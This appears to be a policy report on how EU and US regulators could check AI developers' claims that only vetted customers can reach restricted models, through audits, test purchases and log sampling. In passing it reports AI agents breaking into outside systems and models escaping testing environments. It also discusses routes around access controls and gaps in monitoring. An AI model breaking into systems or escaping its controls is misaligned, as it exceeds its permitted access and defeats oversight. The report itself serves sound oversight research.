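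This is the closest the EU's rules come to requiring outcome evidence. But the Code requires only an "appropriate" depth of assessment and sets no sample size or maximum failure rate. It also lists 11 example methods for monitoring a model after release, including collecting information about breaches of use restrictions. Signatories must consider these examples but don't have to use all of them.

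The Code is more specific about unpublished weights. Signatories must keep a register of every device and location that stores them, encrypt them, and review who has access to them at least every six months. At a minimum, the protection has to withstand both insiders and outside criminals comparable to ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million. A signatory needs independent security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate.

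Signatories also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must describe the versions on offer and how their safeguards differ, which would be useful design evidence about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Signatories must also be ready to describe how other systems use the model, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". Anthropic can't see its customers' prompts on Amazon's Bedrock, so its description of how systems use the model there could be short.

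### Documents, access and fines

The AI Office has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission could ask Anthropic for its files on Mythos 5's approved partners, the number of unapproved users it has found, and the results of any test purchases. If Anthropic has never run a test purchase, the power to request information probably would not let the Commission order one.

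If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to the source code, the weights and the machines that host the model, including any access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the Commission's testers do.

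Switching off the logs stops a developer from studying the tests. But the testers would be using access the provider granted them, so they would learn little about whether its sign-up checks stop forbidden customers. The rules on evaluations don't mention testers applying undercover as ordinary customers.

*Article 93* lets the European Commission require a provider to meet its obligations or reduce a risk, and lets it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a provider offers to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. This may be the most promising way to get a measured breach rate under existing EU law. A developer under investigation could offer to tighten its vetting of partners and have an outside firm test that vetting with 300 applications a year. If the Commission made the offer binding, the developer would have to go through with the tests.

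A provider that breaks the rules, intentionally or through negligence, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same ceiling for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". (Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% or €7.5 million, for failing to comply with information requests, but the official text contains no such figure.)

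The part about misleading information concerns what a provider tells the Commission, so it doesn't obviously apply to a developer's false claim, made in a press release, that only vetted users can reach a model. The AI Office can change this by formally asking the developer whether the claim is true and what evidence supports it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

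Most of those companies may have been asked only about copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes the copyright questions, sent to more than 30 companies, as separate from the security questions, which went to selected leading developers. The security questions covered how developers prevent the theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The monitoring questions could extend to customers who use a model through a cloud platform or an integrator, but the published accounts don't specify whether they did.

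In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which had broken into outside systems that summer.

The AI Office also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about such break-ins after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This is a small but encouraging sign that the office won't rely only on what developers choose to disclose.

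Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it is unclear whether it covers models that escape a testing environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A restricted model could raise a similar question. A developer that offered a model only to American organisations might argue that the model was never on the EU market, even if someone in Berlin accessed it through a contractor.

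The enforcement reported up to early December consists of questions, with no reports of fines or recalls. The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", and it is short of staff. It had 140 employees earlier in 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They could probably read the reports of a few leading developers closely, but they would need outside experts to sample thousands of customer files.

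### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and follow it if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The framework must cover how they secure unreleased weights. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

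The public therefore gets the text of a restriction, but the law doesn't require the developer to publish how often people break it.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about how a large developer follows its own framework. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A false claim that only vetted defenders can use Mythos 5 might well break this ban. A false claim that no Chinese-owned company uses Claude probably wouldn't, unless Anthropic had made the ownership rule part of its framework or linked it to a catastrophic risk.

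Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The law excuses a developer's statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had never measured its breach rate might find this defence easier to use than one that had measured a rate of 5% and announced 1%.

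Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. The group that used Mythos Preview through a contractor apparently never had the weights and hurt nobody, so the same breach today would probably not be reportable on this ground. The EU's Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it is unclear whether a few hobbyists using a model without permission would count as one.

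New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, which already examines how banks check their customers and so may know what to ask developers.

### Deceptive claims and the FTC

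The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a false claim about access without an AI-specific law, because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it.

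This requirement could make developers collect outcome evidence. Suppose a developer advertises to banks that only verified security professionals can use its model. The FTC could ask what the developer knew when it made that claim. Records of identity checks would support a claim that the developer had checked account holders, but they would not show who was using the accounts.

This power exists to protect customers, so the FTC would have to explain why the claim mattered to them. A bank might pay for a tool that its attackers can't get, but few customers choose a chatbot because companies in Beijing are barred from it. A developer can also word its claim carefully. "We prohibit use in China" is literally true even if a million people there use the model, although the FTC can also consider the overall impression the claim gives.

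A first violation of Section 5 usually leads to an order rather than a fine. Breaking that order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. In data-security cases, the FTC's orders have often required outside assessments every two years for up to 20 years. A similar order covering access restrictions could produce better evidence than a fine would. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

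In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). People at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

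In an investigation, the FTC can also demand relevant records from anyone likely to hold them, including companies that made no claim themselves. It could ask AWS for a list of business customers that used Claude, or the software firm for its logs. AWS could not produce text it had already deleted, but billing records last longer and would still identify the paying customers.

### Voluntary testing and three federal bills

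On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, under which developers work with the government voluntarily. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back at the end of that month, it linked its government commitments to this order. It promised to give government testers early access, notify officials about significant misuse patterns, and share its threat reports before publication.

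The government could learn about a large distillation campaign this way, but only after Anthropic had noticed it. The published commitments don't include customer records or tests of sign-up checks, and they set no penalty for failing to meet them. Anthropic called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all leading developers.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three bills proposed in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of leading models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

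The bills would produce evidence at different points. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A regulator could refuse approval until it had seen how the developer planned to limit access, but it would then have only design evidence, because nobody outside the developer would have tried to get past the restrictions. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its evaluators would have less to measure a developer against.

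The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If their job covered access as well as the models' behaviour, they could watch staff vet customers and compare the decisions with the written rules. That would be operating evidence from someone the developer doesn't pay. An evaluator at Anthropic would still not see Bedrock's logs. The bill is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

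### No required breach rate

| Source of power | Must a developer measure breaches? | Can the authority get a reseller's records? | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Must assess safety measures it relies on, but no rate required | Article 91 covers only the model's provider | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| SB 53 | No | No specific power | Up to $1 million per violation |
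| RAISE Act | No | No specific power | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FTC Act | No, but factual claims need a reasonable basis | Yes, during an investigation | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
| June 2026 executive order | No | No | No stated penalty for missing a commitment |

None of these laws requires a developer to report what share of forbidden customers gets access. The EU's Code and the FTC's rule on factual claims could both push a developer to find out, but neither specifies a number or a method.

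Regulators can demand little from resellers either. Amazon signed the EU's Code as a developer of its own models, so the AI Office can question it about those, but this doesn't entitle the office to the records of AWS's Claude customers. Asking Anthropic for access to the machines that host Claude wouldn't help, because Anthropic can't enter the Bedrock accounts. The FTC can get such records only when it is already investigating something. The November rule on renting out advanced chips is an exception because it requires data centres to check their customers, but it covers computing power, not access to a model.

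Penalties for false statements can make developers vaguer, because an investigator can disprove "fewer than 1% of forbidden applicants succeed" but not "we take enforcement seriously." Larger fines would strengthen the incentive to be vague unless the law also required developers to state a number.

A large fine also deters only if the authority is likely enough to find the breach. Suppose lax checks earn a developer €100 million, and a false answer about them could bring a €600 million fine. If the Commission has a 5% chance of discovering the truth, the expected fine is €30 million, which is less than the gain. The chance would have to exceed about 17% for the expected fine to outweigh the gain. (The developer would also have its reputation to consider.) A regulator could raise the chance of discovery by making regular test purchases.

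### Employees who report breaches

Much of what the public knows about failed restrictions came from insiders, such as the ByteDance employees who spoke to journalists. Legal protection for these insiders is uneven.

SB 53 protects a developer's employees if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. A security engineer who found that outsiders were using Mythos 5 would probably qualify. A clerk whose manager told her to approve business customers without checking who owns them might not, because her job has little to do with catastrophic risk. Someone who works for a contractor isn't the developer's employee.

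The AI Office has launched an anonymous reporting tool for people professionally connected to companies that provide or use AI systems. The contractor's employee could be eligible to use it, but the report would have to concern a possible violation of the AI Act. A broken ownership rule might not qualify, even if the employee had excellent evidence of it.

The Code treats a promise not to retaliate as one example of a healthy company culture. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned when they published it that existing legal protections for whistleblowers were limited, and they recommended a dedicated reporting channel. The Commission's tool implements part of that advice. It can hide a whistleblower's name, but a manager may still guess who sent the report if only three people had seen the file.

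### Trade secrets and confidential results

Developers object that publishing the weaknesses in their checks would help people evade those checks. This is a good reason to keep some details private. For example, if test purchases showed that one reseller admitted 18% of forbidden applicants while the developer admitted 1% through direct sales, evaders would learn where to apply if the reseller's name were published.

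Confidentiality is a much weaker reason to withhold the results from a regulator than from the public. Signatories of the EU's Code already give the AI Office their model reports unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets a summary without commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken the safeguards. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, and outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must agree to keep them confidential. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents for similar reasons, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

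Customer names and the exact signs that trigger an investigation are plausibly trade secrets. An overall breach rate is harder to defend as a trade secret, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts already knows roughly how often their applications succeed. Publishing the rate would mostly inform people who aren't trying to get in.

Confidential reporting leaves the public dependent on the regulator, which may lack the staff to check the results or may not want to embarrass a company whose cooperation it needs. A foreign government worried about the same model may never see the report. The regulator could reduce these problems by immediately publishing the number of attempts, the overall success rate and the test dates, then releasing the figures for each reseller once those with weak checks had fixed them and passed a new round of tests.

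## What a developer could hand to a regulator

A regulator that receives the results of 300 test purchases, customer files and a report on a break-in test still has to decide whether this evidence supports the developer's claims. Nuclear and aviation companies address a similar problem by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), interest in safety cases for advanced AI has grown considerably since 2024. An assurance case has the same structure but can support any claim, including one about access.

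The developer starts with a broad claim and splits it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does this for the claim that a model with safeguards keeps the risk of a large-scale harm below a threshold. For example, the claim that only vetted organisations use a model depends on the sub-claim that a cloud platform won't give anyone else access to it. The evidence for that sub-claim might be the platform's contract, a monthly comparison of its customer list with the developer's, and records of the platform refusing access to unapproved testers. The developer then states the remaining doubts, such as whether the platform would notice that a customer had changed owners.

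If the developer has overlooked a route to the model, the main claim can be false even when every sub-claim is true. A case for Mythos Preview with no sub-claim about contractors would have missed the way outsiders got in. A reviewer should therefore look for missing sub-claims before checking the evidence for the listed ones.

### Statements, reviews and audits

How far a regulator can trust the evidence depends on who checked it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes how a developer can set up an internal audit department that reports directly to the board, though the auditors are still the developer's employees.

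In a consultant's review, the company usually chooses the consultant and the questions. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, warned that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). The warning is sound, though her firm sells AI audits and would probably benefit from the stricter standards she wants.

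An independent auditor decides what to examine, gets access to systems, records and staff, and can publish an unfavourable finding. The non-profit evaluator METR has come fairly close to this in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, for which it saw unredacted text and other private material. METR (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage by its models were justified on balance. In a later review, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. These reviews examined the models' behaviour and did not cover who was using them.

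Developers already pay for other audits, but those don't test whether access restrictions hold downstream. A financial auditor might check that AWS paid Anthropic what it owed, but not whether the customers behind the payments were allowed to use Claude. Financial audits also don't guarantee the absence of fraud, though many people think they do. A SOC 2 report covers ordinary security controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observed that outside assessment of protections specific to AI, such as those for model weights, is far less developed.

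### Four levels of assurance

In accounting, limited assurance means that a fairly light check found nothing wrong, and reasonable assurance means that the accountants gathered enough evidence to vouch for a statement. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) along similar lines. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor relies on | Estimated cost | What the auditor could miss |
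|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests through the API, some private documents, the company's word | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of logs, internal records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Access to every system and decision, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
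| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

They recommended AAL-1 for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and counted METR's 2025 review among the first audits at AAL-1. They did not yet consider the top two levels feasible. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that his organisation, AVERI, promotes such audits and plans to pilot them.

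The proposal has a large gap for access restrictions because it covers companies that develop models but not those that only deploy or build on someone else's. An auditor could examine Anthropic thoroughly and never look at a software firm that resells Claude inside its search tool.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The audits cover compliance with a law about catastrophic risk, so they probably wouldn't cover a rule about Chinese ownership. California's SB 53 doesn't cover such a rule either. California has created a registry of AI auditors and plans standards for them, and Virginia is studying a licensing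 scheme, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes external audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December, but the audits have no deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Desai pointed out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. The controls it describes mainly concern what models can do and how they behave. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell access to Claude through their clouds, did not sign the accord.

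### Microsoft's review of an Azure customer

No published audit seems to have tested whether an AI developer's access restrictions hold. The closest completed review concerned a ban on one use of Microsoft's cloud. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians, a use that Microsoft's terms prohibit. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with technical help from a consulting firm (Microsoft, 2025).

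Before the review ended, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said investigators had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account, and the company disabled certain subscriptions and services. According to the trade publication Capacity, the investigators relied on business records and correspondence, not the customer's content. So a provider can sometimes establish that a customer used its services in a forbidden way without reading what the customer stored.

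Microsoft chose the law firm and published a summary itself, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*. The investigators also examined a specific allegation, which is much easier than establishing that no other customer was doing the same. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the work to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

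### An invented file

The developer, its customers and all the figures in this example are invented. The developer offers a powerful model only to organisations it has vetted itself. These organisations send half of their requests directly to the developer, 30% through Cloud A and 20% through Cloud B. The clouds may switch the model on only for organisations on the developer's list.

The developer claims that less than 1% of use in the last quarter came from unvetted organisations. "Use" means requests that the model answered on machines run by the developer, cloud providers or approved customers. A request counts as unvetted unless it came from an approved organisation or a contractor that organisation had registered.

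| Route of failure | Design evidence | Operating evidence | Outcome evidence | Who can check it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | Procedure for checking an organisation, its owners and its representative | 60 approval files picked at random; 2 incomplete | 300 test applications; none succeeded | Testers appointed by the regulator | Some applicants may be more skilled than the testers |
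| Shared account | A hardware key for each named user | Daily comparison of logins with customers' staff lists | 3,000 requests traced; 5 untraceable | Auditor, with customers' help | A borrowed key and PIN look normal |
| Reseller | Contracts that limit both clouds to the approved list | Monthly comparison of the clouds' customers with that list | 60 attempts by unapproved accounts at each cloud; none succeeded | Auditor, if the clouds agree | Some of Cloud B's customers send back no logs |
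| Contractor | Duty to register contractors and their staff | Contractors' user lists and daily logs | 7 of the 3,000 requests came from an unregistered contractor | Auditor, if contracts allow it | Contractors may keep poor logs |
| Copied weights | Encryption, two-person approval, limits on outgoing data | Inventory of copies, record of each access | 20 attempts to take a dummy file; all caught | Specialist security testers | A thief's use would not appear in any log |

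The last row needs a separate claim, because the developer can't count a thief's use towards the 1%.

### From the door to the logs

The vetting process rejected all 300 test applications, which supports a failure rate below 1% for vetting but gives no information about people who already have access. Suppose the model answered 10 million requests in the quarter, and an engineer at an approved organisation lent her login to a relay that sent 300,000 of them. Unvetted users would then account for 3% of use.

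To measure use, the auditor has to draw requests at random from the logs and try to trace each one to a person or program at an approved organisation. Every draw has the same chance of hitting an unvetted request, even if all the unvetted requests came from one account. Random draws therefore avoid the problem of repeated profiles that weakens test purchases.

If an auditor samples 299 requests and finds no unvetted ones, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the unvetted share is below 1%. But if the true share were 0.5%, a sample that small would contain no unvetted requests only 22% of the time, so a developer whose claim was true would usually fail to prove it. With 3,000 requests, the auditor can find up to 20 unvetted ones and still reach the same conclusion. A developer with a true share of 0.5% would then pass about 92% of the time.

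In the invented file, the auditor found seven requests from an unregistered contractor and five that could not be traced. The untraceable requests should count against the developer, since it could otherwise improve its result by keeping worse records. Together, the two groups make up 12 of 3,000 requests, or 0.4%, and the true share could plausibly be as high as 0.65%.

The auditor won't recognise every unvetted request. To estimate how many it misses, testers could borrow logins from customers that agree to help, and mix 50 test requests in with those that the auditor traces. If the auditor recognises 40 of the 50, the upper limit rises from 0.65% to about 0.81% (0.65 ÷ 0.8). The claim still holds, but only narrowly, because with so few tests the true recognition rate could be below 70%, which would raise the limit further.

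The claim fails because some of Cloud B's customers run the model on private networks that send back no logs. Judging by their bills, these customers account for 4% of all requests. If all of those requests were unvetted, unvetted use could be almost 5% of the total, even though the rest of the sample looks good. The developer could narrow its claim to "less than 1% of logged use, which was 96% of the total". To keep the original wording, it would have to get the unlogged share below about 0.2%, perhaps by requiring those customers to run attested software that keeps a log.

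### Disclosures against the developer's interest

A developer that reported only on its direct sales and Cloud A would have met its target. The regulator should therefore require the developer to list every channel, including internal tools and contractors' platforms, and to state each channel's estimated traffic and whether logs exist for it.

Anthropic disclosed a gap of this kind in 2026. Its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms. Even a fully accurate audit of the public version of Claude could have missed this. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an auditor examines the most visible system and assumes the others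 are similar.

The file should also list every known incident, with the date it began, the date the developer learned of it and who found it. If journalists or customers found three of the last four breaches, the developer's monitoring is probably poor, even if its documentation looks thorough. Anthropic would have had to record that it learned of the Mythos Preview breach from reporters after two weeks.

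Changes since the last review can make good evidence obsolete. If Cloud B had started selling the model on 15 August, test purchases from July would not cover its sales. A new sign-up form or a looser rule for contractors could have a similar effect. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of those conditions changes.

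If a developer refuses to let the auditor see something without giving a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds records. In the invented file, that would mean counting an uncooperative cloud provider's traffic as unvetted.

### Who pays, and how often

The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard are the usual examples of what can go wrong when auditors depend on the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues list alternatives, including payment by insurers, a levy on the industry and a fund run by a regulator, but found too little evidence to recommend one. A fund seems the best fit for access restrictions. An insurer would mainly care about losses it has to cover, and a customer in Beijing who uses Claude for homework breaches the restrictions without causing such a loss. The regulator could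 collect the money from developers and choose the auditor itself.

The cost isn't a serious obstacle for the largest companies. A $1 million audit would cost a developer just above the Illinois threshold 0.2% of its revenue. A small laboratory might struggle to afford one, so its regulator could ask for a smaller sample and accept a weaker claim.

Control over publication matters as much as payment. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI had the final say in 2025 over which parts of outside evaluators' reports appeared in its system cards, the documents that accompany its models. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than evaluators had in earlier work.

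In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact sensitive material, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, objected that embedded auditors make friends with the staff and become reluctant to criticise them (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Rotating the auditors would help, though each new team would need time to learn the systems.

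The checks can run at different intervals. Software can compare logins with staff lists every day. The log sample has to be quarterly because the claim is quarterly. If each of the 3,000 requests took ten minutes to trace, the sample would take 500 hours a quarter, or roughly one full-time job. Testers could spread the 300 applications over a year, in which case the developer should describe the result as annual. A full review of the procedures once a year is probably enough, with an extra one after a breach or when a new cloud provider starts selling the model.

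### The risk of paperwork

Sceptics expect such files to become a formality. They predict that staff will learn what the auditor looks for and produce it, the auditor will check that each document exists, and nobody will ask whether outsiders are using the model. Brundage and colleagues share this fear and point to financial auditing, where a focus on procedure can hide larger problems.

The table's design and operating columns are the most exposed to this, because a developer can fill both with documents its own staff wrote. The outcome column is harder to fill by routine, as long as the testers are unannounced and the auditor draws the sample. The regulator could also retrace 100 of the 3,000 requests itself. If it disagreed with the auditor about more than a handful, it would have grounds to reject the whole sample.

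A regulator should also be suspicious of a developer that passes every quarter without changing anything. In the invented file, the developer would have to register a contractor, complete two approval files and either connect Cloud B's private customers or narrow its claim. If the next file doesn't record whether it did these things, the regulator should ask why. A busy regulator could still read an honest file and conclude that the problem is being handled when 4% of use remains unlogged, so the developer should state that share in the first paragraph, next to the claim.
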